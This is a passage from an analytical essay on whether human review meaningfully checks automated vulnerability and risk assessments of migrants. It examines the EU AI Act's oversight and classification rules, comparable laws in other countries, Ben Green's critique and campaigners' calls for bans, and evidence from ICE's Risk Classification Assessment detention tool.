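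The judgment also requires member states to give reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound and whether the processing discriminated. The unit must keep records that allow others to check its work. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion should prevail. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because people might be unable to explain why such a system had picked out a particular passenger. That would make the match hard to review and hard for the passenger to challenge in court.

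Designers could build a vulnerability tool that meets all these standards. But the Court was interpreting a directive on passenger data, and no equivalent ruling requires an authority to recheck people whom a vulnerability tool did not flag.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the matter from the side of the product. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk and sets requirements for the software and for the organisations that use it. Under Article 14, the developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

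- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is sensible, and an organisation that met it would avoid several common causes of nominal review.

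Article 14, however, requires only that someone be able to review each output, not that anyone actually do so. An official responsible for a screening centre might understand the model thoroughly, have full power to override it, watch the daily totals for anything odd, and never open the file of the nineteen-year-old woman. This would arguably satisfy the article.

The Act requires a human check of each result in one situation, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception matters little for vulnerability tools, which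 usually don't need to identify anybody from afar, but it means that the Act's most demanding form of human review can be absent at borders.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an authority cannot avoid the high-risk classification by promising that a person will be involved. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the developer's intended purpose for the system, which human involvement cannot change. Human involvement can help show that the software performs only a narrow or preparatory task and so qualifies for the filter that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency warned about. But the filter is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a particular person, so it cannot exempt a program that scores a named arrival's health, debts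 and family situation.

The guidelines are not law. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of the year. In the chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

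### Whether the Act covers vulnerability tools at all

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The main list for border work is in Annex III, point 7. Entry 7(b) covers AI that assesses a risk "posed by a natural person", such as a security risk, irregular migration or a danger to public health, whereas a vulnerability tool assesses danger to the person. Under 7(b), a program that screens for tuberculosis is therefore high-risk if its purpose is to protect other people in the building, but not if its purpose is to get the patient to a doctor.

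The list of uses is exhaustive, as the European Commission stresses, and only a formal amendment can extend it. A vulnerability tool is therefore high-risk only if it fits some other entry. No court has ruled on this, and the draft guidelines give a direct answer only for some tools that detect vulnerability to trafficking. The analysis below is an interpretation of the text, applied to three hypothetical tools.

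The Act covers a tool only if it is an AI system. In one of its border examples, the Commission notes that an engine that merely applies rules is not an AI system. Elsewhere, the draft gives static questionnaires with fixed scoring as an example of rule-based matching without adaptive or inferential features. The asylum agency's tool for identifying special needs would therefore almost certainly fall outside the Act, and so would the points score in the nineteen-year-old's case. The GDPR would still apply to both. Adding a trained component to the rules changes the classification. In the border example, an AI module works out which routes and seasons have high overstay rates, and the rules engine applies the result to named travellers. The Commission treats the two together as one high-risk system. By the same logic, a questionnaire whose weights came from a trained model might well count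 as AI, even if calculating the final score took only simple addition.

Point 6(a) covers AI that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and the Commission explicitly includes systems that detect vulnerability to trafficking, including in migration. The Commission describes a score based on indicators such as a person's age, missing documents, travel with an unrelated adult and signs that someone else is controlling them. It also notes that false negatives combined with over-reliance may lead the authorities to withhold protection.

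But point 6(a) has two conditions that exclude much border work. The user must be a law enforcement authority or a body acting for or supporting one, and the tool must look for potential future victims. Border police trying to prevent exploitation would be covered. A reception agency running the same software would probably not be, unless it were acting for the police. On a strict reading, a tool that looks for people whom traffickers have already exploited would not be covered either. In practice the two groups overlap, and whether the nineteen-year-old woman is a past or future victim may depend on what happens that evening.

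Point 7(c) may fill part of the gap. It covers AI that helps an authority examine whether someone is eligible for asylum, a visa or a residence permit. The Commission includes early steps in the examination if they are relevant to the decision on the merits. The tool seems to be covered if the trafficking score goes into the asylum file and affects how the caseworker assesses the woman's account, but probably not if the score only determines whether she sees a social worker.

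Point 7(c) could arguably be read more widely. The Commission lets software that sorts visa files use the filter only if the software does not determine "the applicable procedural track", which suggests that the Commission regards the choice of track as part of the examination. A vulnerability finding can affect that choice by taking someone out of the border procedure. However, 7(c) concerns eligibility for a status, and a change of procedure does not make anyone eligible for one.

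Suppose a tool assesses asylum seekers' housing needs and ranks them for the few ground-floor rooms and the few places in a women's shelter. Point 5(a), on essential public benefits and services, fits this tool much better than point 7(c), which does not fit because nobody's status depends on the room. The Commission's examples for point 5(a) include a system that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency, and another that divides scarce hours of home care among people who are all entitled to it. The examples do not mention asylum accommodation, but it would be odd to protect a citizen waiting for a council flat and not an asylum seeker waiting for a bed. The Commission also describes the people this entry protects as typically dependent on the service and in a vulnerable position towards the authority.

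The Commission does not treat AI that finds people who may need preventive care as high-risk, provided nobody uses the results to prioritise people or influence their access. An authority might claim the same exemption by arguing that its program only identifies needs. But the Commission treats a program as high-risk if it determines whether an application for healthcare gets an in-depth examination, even if a caseworker formally takes that step, because the program's preliminary assessment is decisive. With that example, the Commission comes close to rejecting the ministries' argument about triage, at least for health and welfare services.

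Point 1(b) covers AI that uses biometric data, such as a person's face or way of walking, to place people in sensitive categories. The Commission gives the example of a camera system at a border crossing that infers foreigners' age and sex. It concludes that the system is not high-risk under this point, because the GDPR does not list age or sex as sensitive data, but adds that point 7(b) could apply if the authorities use the result to assess the risk that the foreigners pose. A system that estimates a boy is sixteen could therefore be high-risk if the authorities use the estimate to judge whether he is dangerous, but not if they use it to judge whether he should have a guardian.

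Point 7(c) offers a way round this as well. The Commission includes software that infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech, because the result helps the examiner decide what to accept as proven. Software that infers age from a photograph similarly helps the examiner decide whether to accept the applicant's stated age, so it should arguably be high-risk too if the estimate enters the asylum examination. But authorities often settle age before that examination starts, to decide who gets a guardian and a place in a children's home.

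| Entry in Annex III | Trafficking-victim tool | Housing-needs tool | Age tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(b): risk posed by the person | No | No | Only if age serves to assess danger |
| 7(c): examination of an asylum, visa or residence claim | Yes, if the score affects the claim | Probably not | Arguably, if the estimate affects the claim |
| 6(a): risk of becoming a victim of crime | Yes for law enforcement and future victims; otherwise doubtful | No | No |
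| 5(a): essential public services | Possibly, if it controls access to care | Probably | Possibly, if it decides who gets children's housing |
| 1(b): sensitive categories from biometric data | Not if it uses a questionnaire | Not if it uses a questionnaire | No, on the Commission's example |

The method of assessment can matter as much as the purpose. A system that used video of arrivals walking to pick out those who seemed ill would infer health from the body, which 1(b) covers. One that analysed their faces for signs of fear would be an emotion recognition system, which is high-risk under 1(c).

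The gaps probably exist because the legislators had danger and eligibility in mind when they wrote the border list and did not think of vulnerability as a separate purpose. They do not seem to follow from a belief that helpful software is harmless, since under 5(a) the Commission counts systems that grant benefits as high-risk along with those that refuse them. Article 14 and the duty to use competent overseers do not apply to a tool outside Annex III. Neither does Article 86, under which a person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

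### When the duties begin

Even for the tools that the Act covers, the duties have been delayed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and under the revised timetable in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties for the uses in Annex III, which include border management, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company executives, describes the underlying obligations as unchanged.

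The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Systems already in use have longer. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before a cut-off date. These databases include Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the system for ETIAS. For other high-risk systems that public authorities already use, the deadline in the 2024 text is 2 August 2030. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the amendment delays the dates for public authorities.

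The timing favours early adopters. An authority that introduced a trained vulnerability model when screening began in June 2026 might use it for about four years before Article 14 applied, assuming the model is high-risk at all. Until then, any individual review would have to come from the GDPR and the asylum rules.

### Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany

Other governments have also found it difficult to define how much human involvement is enough. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act lets organisations automate more decisions than before if people can learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits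 on significant decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data, so a British vulnerability score that used medical answers would still face something like the old restriction.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive also covers software that makes a "related assessment", so a department could not avoid it by calling a vulnerability score preparatory. Whether a person must make the final decision depends on the level the department assigns. A department that sees the score as a way to offer extra help may rate its impact as moderate, although a missed case can have a very high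 impact on someone in detention.

In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in a memorandum known as M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who use them and ensure suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. The "principal basis" test resembles the one in the SCHUFA case and has the same weakness, because outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applies unless they know how officials use a score.

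Germany's cabinet approved a bill on AI in migration administration in July 2026, and the Bundestag was still debating it in late November, according to Köver and Biselli's *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (2026) on the news site netzpolitik.org. The bill covers asylum, visas and residence permits. Authorities could use applicants' personal data to develop and train software, including sensitive data if they observe certain safeguards. They could also analyse cases automatically for general patterns and, if they doubt what an applicant has told them, automatically compare it with public information from the internet. Deutschlandfunk's *Behörden sollen KI bei Asylanträgen nutzen dürfen* (2026) reports that only people are to make the final decision on asylum. *ألمانيا تستخدم الذكاء الاصطناعي في معالجة طلبات اللجوء*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports a further assurance that legal assessments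 will stay entirely with caseworkers.

The bill's explanatory notes cast doubt on that second assurance. In an example that Köver and Biselli quote, developers would train a system on the conditions for deciding an asylum claim, which statements satisfy them, and how to check the evidence. A caseworker may still sign the decision, but the software would have done a good part of the legal assessment. The pattern analysis raises a similar doubt. One of its sample questions is whether the authorities reject people with certain characteristics unusually often, which could expose discrimination. But to the two journalists, the analysis looks like a way of sorting applications into simple ones and ones that need a closer look. An applicant whose case is classed as simple may get very little of an official's attention.

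*Almanya'ya gidecekler dikkat! Vize işlemlerinde yeni dönem*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports that the refugee organisation Pro Asyl and the welfare association Arbeiterwohlfahrt worry that, despite the promise of a human decision, overloaded officials will accept the software's suggestions without questioning them enough. Local authorities' associations warned that immigration offices would need more training and better technology to apply the law.

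## The case that individual review is not enough

The worry that overloaded German officials will follow the software's suggestions applies to any law that relies on a person to catch a program's mistakes. If the person rarely catches them, the review adds little protection and may make a poor tool look safe. Many critics of automated assessment agree on this but disagree about the remedy. Some want institutional oversight, meaning checks on the tool as a whole before and during its use. Others want governments to ban some or all such tools at borders.

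### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a detailed case for institutional oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others let a computer advise but stress that the official is free to disagree. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a computer-generated score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The rest ask for "meaningful" involvement by someone who understands the tool and guards against relying on it too much, as Article 14 of the AI Act does.

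All three approaches assume that people can do the job. Green argues that the evidence is against this.

A token reviewer is enough to satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions. The restriction also misses tools that only influence a decision, though the SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap after Green wrote. Letting officials disagree with a tool helps only if they disagree in the right cases, and in the studies Green reviewed they often followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Explanations do not reliably help either, and can make people trust a wrong result more. Even a clear and accurate explanation of the nineteen-year-old woman's score would contain no hint that she is pregnant.

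Green has also given a more mundane reason, telling the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was talking about people who review banned Gmail accounts, but an official with seven days to screen a boatload of arrivals has the same problem.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later paper that proposes a framework for human oversight, is more cautious. It concludes that oversight can fail easily and that researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which it works, which leaves open that it works in some settings. The officials who rejected most of the passenger-data matches are some evidence against Green's argument. But they were reviewing a risk tool and had a record to check each match against. Someone reviewing a vulnerability score usually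 has no such record, so Green's argument is probably stronger for vulnerability assessment than for airline security.

### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that ineffective review is itself harmful. It gives an authority false confidence to adopt a tool it might otherwise have rejected, and it lets the people responsible for the tool avoid the consequences. The software vendor can argue that its product only advises, and the agency can argue that its officers make the decisions. If a trafficking victim is then detained, the file carries the name of an officer who did not choose the questions, the threshold or the eleven-minute interview length.

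*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, describes a slightly different outcome, in which neither the operator nor the algorithm bears full responsibility. It also notes that staff often lack clear guidelines on when to override. Both outcomes seem likely. After a scandal, managers may blame the officer, while in an ordinary case nobody answers for the mistake because nobody notices it. The prospect of blame may also discourage overrides, since officers can defend a mistake by citing the score only if they followed it.

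In a 2022 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, Madeleine Forster argues that asylum systems are especially ill-suited to relying on a human reviewer. To control a tool effectively, she argues, reviewers need expertise, information that did not come from the tool, and the authority to reject its results in practice as well as in law. Many national asylum systems are underfunded and train their decision-makers too little, and courts may overturn their refusals on appeal. Politicians may also put pressure on decision-makers. A government that wants more detention is unlikely to support an official who often finds reasons for release.

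Forster's example is the computerised assessment that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since 2013 to help decide whom to detain. It mainly assesses risk, though it also records vulnerabilities. Researchers she cites found that officials had changed the tool's variables and weights to suit the policy of the day, until in effect it could no longer recommend release. An officer reviewing one file would see a recommendation to detain, but only someone comparing thousands of files could tell that everyone else was getting the same one. Institutional oversight also needs somebody outside the institution, because ICE ran the tool and an internal audit might just have confirmed that it was working as intended.

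### Proof before use

Green proposes two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Then the public must review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency may adopt the tool. The agency would have to show beforehand that the tool is appropriate, whereas at present critics usually have to show that it does harm, often without access to it. Chatham House reports that courts have moved some way in this direction by expecting public bodies to do everything reasonable to prevent unlawful bias in new technology.

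Whether oversight works is a narrower question than whether the software is useful. Suppose an authority writes 200 realistic case files, 40 of them about vulnerable people, and tests its officers and its software on them. Officers working alone identify 24 of the 40, the software alone identifies 30, and officers who can see the software's results identify 27, all with the same number of false flags. The software helps the officers identify three more people, but their review makes the result worse than the software's alone, because they reject at least three of its correct flags. An authority that published only the comparison between officers with and without the software could truthfully report an improvement and still have no evidence that human review protects anyone.

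The AI Act does not require this kind of test. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but having that power is not evidence that officials use it well. The article also requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (as reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025), but it does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

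System-wide challenges can succeed even against tools that only sort people. Forster describes a Dutch case about another risk assessment tool, software that picked out welfare recipients for fraud investigation. A person investigated each case afterwards, but the court still found a breach of the right to privacy because, without access to the system, it could not judge whether the intrusion was necessary. The British government withdrew algorithms that sorted immigration applications after claimants went to court to have them disclosed and tested for bias, though it denied that they were biased. Forster wants transparency rules to cover such intermediate steps, including vulnerability assessments that rely on profiling.

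Green's second stage, public approval, fits borders less well than his first. It may restrain a tool that affects voters, such as one that checks benefit claims. But people who have just arrived have no vote, and many voters may want fewer of them to stay. A parliament could therefore approve a vulnerability score even after learning in an open review that it misses a third of trafficking victims.

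### Why some groups want a ban

This imbalance of power is central to the case for prohibition. Access Now's joint statement *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, from December 2022, argued that governments present AI as a benefit to society, while migrants experience it as part of a wider system of surveillance, criminalisation and discrimination. On this view, an official's review cannot make the tool safe, because the official belongs to the same system. In February 2023, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition launched to campaign on technology and migration in Europe. Its leading members at the time included Access Now, European Digital Rights and PICUM, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

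Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* lists the four demands in the campaigners' statement, which include banning unacceptable uses of AI in migration and requiring transparency and oversight for the rest. The campaigners therefore accept oversight in some cases, and the argument is about which uses to ban. Green also accepts that governments should rule out some algorithms completely.

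Amnesty International's *Advocacy Briefing for Defending the Rights of Refugees, Asylum Seekers, and Migrants* (2025) builds on the coalition's recommendations and has the most detailed list of proposed bans. The list includes automated risk assessment, scoring and profiling in migration and asylum, the use of health and other sensitive data to give individuals a risk score, and software said to read emotions or detect lies. Amnesty objects that profiling systems assess people on factors beyond their control, and that software makes old discrimination look neutral. A more careful reviewer would not resolve these objections, because Amnesty thinks the state should not be making such judgements at all.

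It is less clear whether Amnesty's proposed ban would cover vulnerability tools. The briefing describes the prohibited systems as ones that determine whether people pose a risk of unlawful activity or a security threat, which a score meant to find pregnant women does not do. But Amnesty also wants to prohibit automated profiling of individuals in this context, and it defines profiling broadly enough to include evaluating someone's health or economic situation. Read literally, that would cover the questionnaire in the nineteen-year-old's case. The reasons for the ban apply less well to vulnerability tools because a flag brings help, though they apply better where the lack of a flag leads to detention.

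The British Home Office plans to use facial age estimation, a form of vulnerability assessment, from 2027 to help decide whether an asylum seeker is a child. Human Rights Watch has called for an outright halt to the tool. In *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026), it notes that official guidance gives the tool an advisory role "for now". It warns that pilots often lead to wider use, and that a system's role often changes from advisory to authoritative as people come to depend on it. Its example is the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, which began as a trial and expanded over a decade.

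The warning is plausible, but evidence from one police force does not show how often this happens. Authorities do sometimes abandon tools, but it took litigation for the British government to drop its immigration algorithms and a change of president for the US government to drop CBP One. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* similarly argues that a system becomes difficult to change once an institution has built it into its work, and that evidence of harm may arrive too late to be of use.

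Campaigners also doubt that people could appeal in practice. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations asked the Home Office how asylum seekers could examine an age estimate, contest it and appeal against the decisions that followed. They complained that the published guidance was not detailed enough to judge the safeguards. Even with a formal right of appeal, a person who has just arrived would have to discover that software was involved, find a lawyer and explain the error through an interpreter, perhaps from detention. Amnesty wants people to have remedies they can use without endangering their asylum claims, and wants public interest organisations to be able to bring cases themselves. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make evidence about AI easier to deal with in civil claims, but withdrew it in February 2025. According to *Doctrine as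 a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties under the AI Act, the Commission has proposed no successor.

Legislators have mostly declined to ban these tools. *A clear and present danger*, Kilpatrick and Jones's 2022 briefing for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, urged the EU to prohibit individual risk assessment and profiling in migration. The final AI Act instead classed such risk assessment as high-risk. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) responded that the Act had created a separate legal framework for migration control, policing and national security. The 2026 amendments added new prohibitions, but AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out that they left it legal to use emotion recognition on migrants.

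### If officers are no better

Border officials make serious mistakes without any software. The Star's *UK use of AI age estimation tech on migrants fuels rights fears* (2025) describes Jean, a boy from central Africa who said British border officials put his age at 26 when he was 16. They told him he was too tall to be 16, and he went to live among hundreds of adults. Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories themselves cite research suggesting that officials now misidentify children as adults and have deported some of them. A ban on AI age estimation would leave those officials to decide ages.

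Green answers that a government that rejects an algorithm need not keep the status quo or give officers unchecked discretion, because it can change the procedure in other ways. Amnesty similarly wants authorities to look for less intrusive alternatives first, and Romania's experience suggests that a standard interview routine can help without any software. Human Rights Watch adds that the Home Office would be putting an unreliable tool into a process that is already flawed. If the same officers use the tool to make decisions, their errors may combine with its errors.

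This is a good answer where the government will pay for the alternative. A quiet room, a nurse and another half hour would probably have helped the nineteen-year-old woman more than any score. But a ministry that won't fund them may have to choose between software and officers working as they do now, and in that case how the two compare matters a great deal.

A ban might also leave officers' errors unmeasured. Someone can rerun a program on the same file, changing only the applicant's nationality, to see whether the result changes, but nobody can rerun an officer's past impression this way. Forster reports a related hope that tools able to search for signs of risk could also search for signs of discrimination, though some experts doubt that this is feasible.

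Supporters of prohibition can reply that a state can study its own officers without scoring arrivals. Amnesty International wants authorities to collect and publish data on discriminatory effects, broken down by group, and to have an independent body oversee their impact assessments. An authority could also ask specialists to reassess a random sample of the people its officers had seen. But authorities could have done this long before they had any software, and measured rates are still very hard to find. That gives the objection to prohibition some force. Software does not solve the problem, though, because its log records the score but not whether the score was right.

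Green's demand for evidence before use raises a further problem. Officers cannot show how well they correct a tool until they have worked with it, and a laboratory exercise leaves out the queue, the interpreter and the frightened person across the table. Green would have agencies run experiments before adoption, without requiring certainty. They would stop the project if it failed in the laboratory, and continue to monitor the tool if they adopted it.

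Human Rights Watch is much less willing to accept a trial on real people. Courthouse News' *AI age checks at UK border spark warnings over child safety* says that British ministers expect age estimation to help officers make better-informed decisions, and that the Home Office reports promising results from extensive testing. Human Rights Watch replies that the Home Office has not published those results. Anna Bacciarelli, a Human Rights Watch researcher, argues in a statement published by the legal campaign group Foxglove (2026) that the Home Office's own trials showed the system to be flawed and discriminatory, and that there is no safe and legal way to proceed.

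There is some tension in this position. EIN's *Rights group says facial age estimation cannot account for children* reports an earlier complaint by Human Rights Watch that nobody had properly and independently tested these tools in real conditions. Such tests would have to use the faces of real asylum-seeking children, and the organisation doubts that anyone could lawfully obtain their photographs for training. An authority could reduce the danger by running the software without letting anyone act on its results, but it would still be collecting data from children who are hardly free to refuse. Someone who finds that unacceptable in itself has a reason to oppose the tool whatever the tests show.

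### Three questions of fact

Some objections would remain whatever the evidence showed. A person may be owed a hearing even if the score is right, and Amnesty would object to profiling even if the system were accurate. But most of the practical disagreement depends on three factual questions that someone could in principle answer.

If officers reliably find the people the tool misses, the case for reviewing every assessment is strong, and Green's main objection fails. If they do not, ministries may conclude that review wastes money, while Green would conclude that the agency cannot use review to justify the tool.

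Ministries need to know how many vulnerable people the software and the officers each miss before they can claim an improvement. Critics need the same figures, broken down by group, to show how much a tool discriminates in practice. If nobody can obtain these figures, no agency can meet Green's standard of proof, and his proposal effectively bans the tools.

The border authority holds the files, controls access to the people it assesses, and often has a political interest in what a check of the tool would find. Institutional oversight is therefore a real alternative to prohibition only if someone independent has enough access to find failures and the power to stop the tool from being used.

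## Do officers correct the tool's mistakes?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from the ICE detention tool that Forster criticised, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which was first introduced in 2012. Researchers have obtained the tool's rules and its results in hundreds of thousands of cases. Most of this evidence concerns risk, but the tool begins by checking for vulnerability. No comparable records seem to be public for a tool that assesses vulnerability alone.

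The RCA covers people in ICE custody, including some whom border officers hand over and others who come from prisons or from arrests far inland.

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to publish the program's method, after a series of requests, a lawsuit and a settlement with the government. The released files include a spreadsheet called the rules matrix, which contains the values behind each recommendation. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) compared the rules with 454,891 decisions to detain or release people between 2012 and 2016.

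### From answers to a recommendation

An officer interviewed the person, and the program combined the answers with immigration and criminal records. It used more than 100 factors, divided into four parts. The first part recorded vulnerabilities, and the second checked whether the law required detention. The other two scored the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, which ICE calls flight risk.

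In the first version, an offence scored two to seven points, depending on its severity, and older convictions usually counted for less. Drink-driving and domestic violence scored seven, as much as homicide. A total of four or less meant low danger to the public, and twelve or more meant high danger. For flight risk, ties to the United States, such as close family or a settled address, took points off, and a person needed minus five or lower to count as low risk.

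The program then looked up the two results in a grid. It could recommend release, detention with the option of release on bond, or detention without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. ICE changed the grid in January 2014 and again in February 2015.

| Danger to the public | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | 2014 to early 2015 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
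| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

ICE also changed the scores that determined a person's place in the grid. In 2013, for example, a man with a low flight risk and one recent conviction, for drug possession, would have scored two points for the conviction. The program would have rated him a low danger and recommended release. In 2014 ICE raised the score for that conviction to four and lowered the limit for a low danger rating to three. The program would then have rated the same man a medium danger and left his case to a supervisor.

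The 2015 rules for flight risk were even harder on recent arrivals. Entering without authorisation after January 2014 added fourteen points. The ties that still counted could remove at most five, leaving nine, the minimum score for high risk. The rules therefore rated a new arrival who had entered this way as a high flight risk even if she had a citizen child, a settled address and many relatives living with her, regardless of the officer's opinion.

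After the program made its recommendation, an officer recorded whether they agreed and gave reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then made the final decision. Formally, every case had individual review. But ICE did not show the results to the person, their lawyer or the immigration judge, so nobody outside the agency could point out a wrong entry.

### The vulnerability check

The first part of the RCA listed eleven "special vulnerabilities", including serious illness, disability, pregnancy, being someone's main carer, and having survived torture, sexual abuse or trafficking. Marking one did not lower either of a person's scores, but it changed the recommendation. Unless the rules required ICE to detain the person, the program recommended release if both scores were low and otherwise left the decision to a supervisor. ICE had told the UN refugee agency that it would not detain vulnerable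 people unless a statute required it.

Officers marked 27,345 people as vulnerable, or 6% of the total. ICE detained 17,188 of them (63%). The law did not require detention for 21,674 of the people marked as vulnerable, but ICE still detained 12,321 of that group (57%). Koulish and Evans give 45% for this group because they divide by everyone marked as vulnerable, including those whom ICE had to detain.

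These figures show that ICE broke its promise, but the flag probably still got some people out of detention. ICE released 37% of the people marked as vulnerable and only about 6% of everyone else. Some of that gap may have other causes. The largest group marked as vulnerable was main carers, mostly women, whom ICE might have released more often anyway. An officer who had already decided to release someone also had a reason to tick a box.

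Most decisions to detain vulnerable people do not count as overrides. If the program left a pregnant woman's case to a supervisor and the supervisor detained her, the detention went against ICE's promise but did not override a recommendation. In its training material, ICE told supervisors that a vulnerability did not dictate the outcome and that each field office's circumstances would influence the decision.

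An override rate also leaves out vulnerabilities that officers failed to mark. Koulish and Evans consider 6% implausibly low because, in a random sample of the cases, 17% of the people were women and 37% came from Guatemala, Honduras or El Salvador, where many people flee violence. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many cases officers missed. If the nineteen-year-old woman had been in ICE custody and had denied being pregnant, the record might show a person with no vulnerabilities and an officer who agreed with the program.

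### Which recommendations officers rejected

In about 22% of cases, the program made no recommendation and a supervisor made the decision. This figure is not an override rate, because in these cases supervisors had no recommendation to override.

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) used data from 1.4 million RCA cases to study how often officers and supervisors recorded disagreement. Officers' disagreement fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the November 2012 presidential election, although ICE used the same version of the program throughout. It rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

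The first change may mean that officers were getting used to a new system. The second is harder to explain that way. The officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump, and Koulish and Calvo found a measurable effect on officers' decisions in the days after the endorsement. During 2015 and 2016, officers also disagreed with the program more on Thursdays and less on Fridays, and it seems unlikely that its mistakes followed the same pattern.

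Officers also disagreed with the program more often when it rated someone a low risk than a high risk. Koulish and Calvo treat this as a sign of punitive bias. One possible reason is that officials may face public anger if someone they release commits a crime, while few people hear about it when they detain someone harmless. The program may instead have been too lenient and the officers right. Nobody can rule this out without knowing what the people in detention would have done if released.

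Some overrides had little to do with the individual case. Evans and Koulish found in the released documents that when ICE introduced the program nationwide, it told supervisors they could depart from a recommendation to follow existing local policy on detention and bond. An office that had always refused bond for a certain offence could therefore keep refusing it, and ICE would count each refusal as an override even if nobody had found a mistake in the file.

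### How overrides changed the program

ICE judged the program partly by how often its staff overrode it. In January 2014, ICE told field offices that it was revising the scores to fit both its priorities and officers' actual decisions, and that supervisors should therefore need to override the program less often. Koulish and Evans count nineteen changes to the program between 2012 and 2016.

In effect, ICE was treating its officers' decisions as the correct answers against which to compare the tool's assessments. This would have been a sensible way to improve the program if the officers were usually right, but Koulish and Evans found that ICE had never validated the flight-risk score externally or checked the danger score against later offending. An officer who kept detaining harmless people would have helped to produce a rule that recommended detaining more of them. Once the rule changed,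 the officer would no longer need to override it, so those detentions would no longer be counted as disagreements.

Not every revision made the tool harsher. In 2014, ICE extended the recommendation of release to people with a low danger score and a medium flight risk. The 2015 changes also owed a good deal to the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, which targeted recent arrivals and people with convictions, so officers' preferences were not the only influence on the program.

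Detention rose sharply alongside these changes. ICE detained 73% of people without bond in the first period and 92% in the third, while the share it released fell from 10% to 6%. Changes in whom ICE arrested probably account for part of the rise.

### The end of release recommendations

Supervisors disagreed with the program's recommendations much more often after Trump took office in January 2017. For people it rated a low danger to the public, they overrode about 15% of recommendations in February and almost 40% in May. In June, ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release. Overrides then fell quickly, which would have looked like an improvement to a manager who checked only the override rate.

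The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, who were challenging the program in court, used the government's own data to analyze its recommendations in New York. They found that it had recommended detention without bond for 53% of "low risk" people between 2013 and 2017, and for 97% between June 2017 and September 2019 (The Intercept, 2020).

ICE changed the program on a single day, 5 June 2017. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses that change to estimate how much officers relied on the program. It looks for a sudden jump in decisions at that date, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The people in custody are unlikely to have changed much overnight, so a jump in the release rate probably came from the change to the software.

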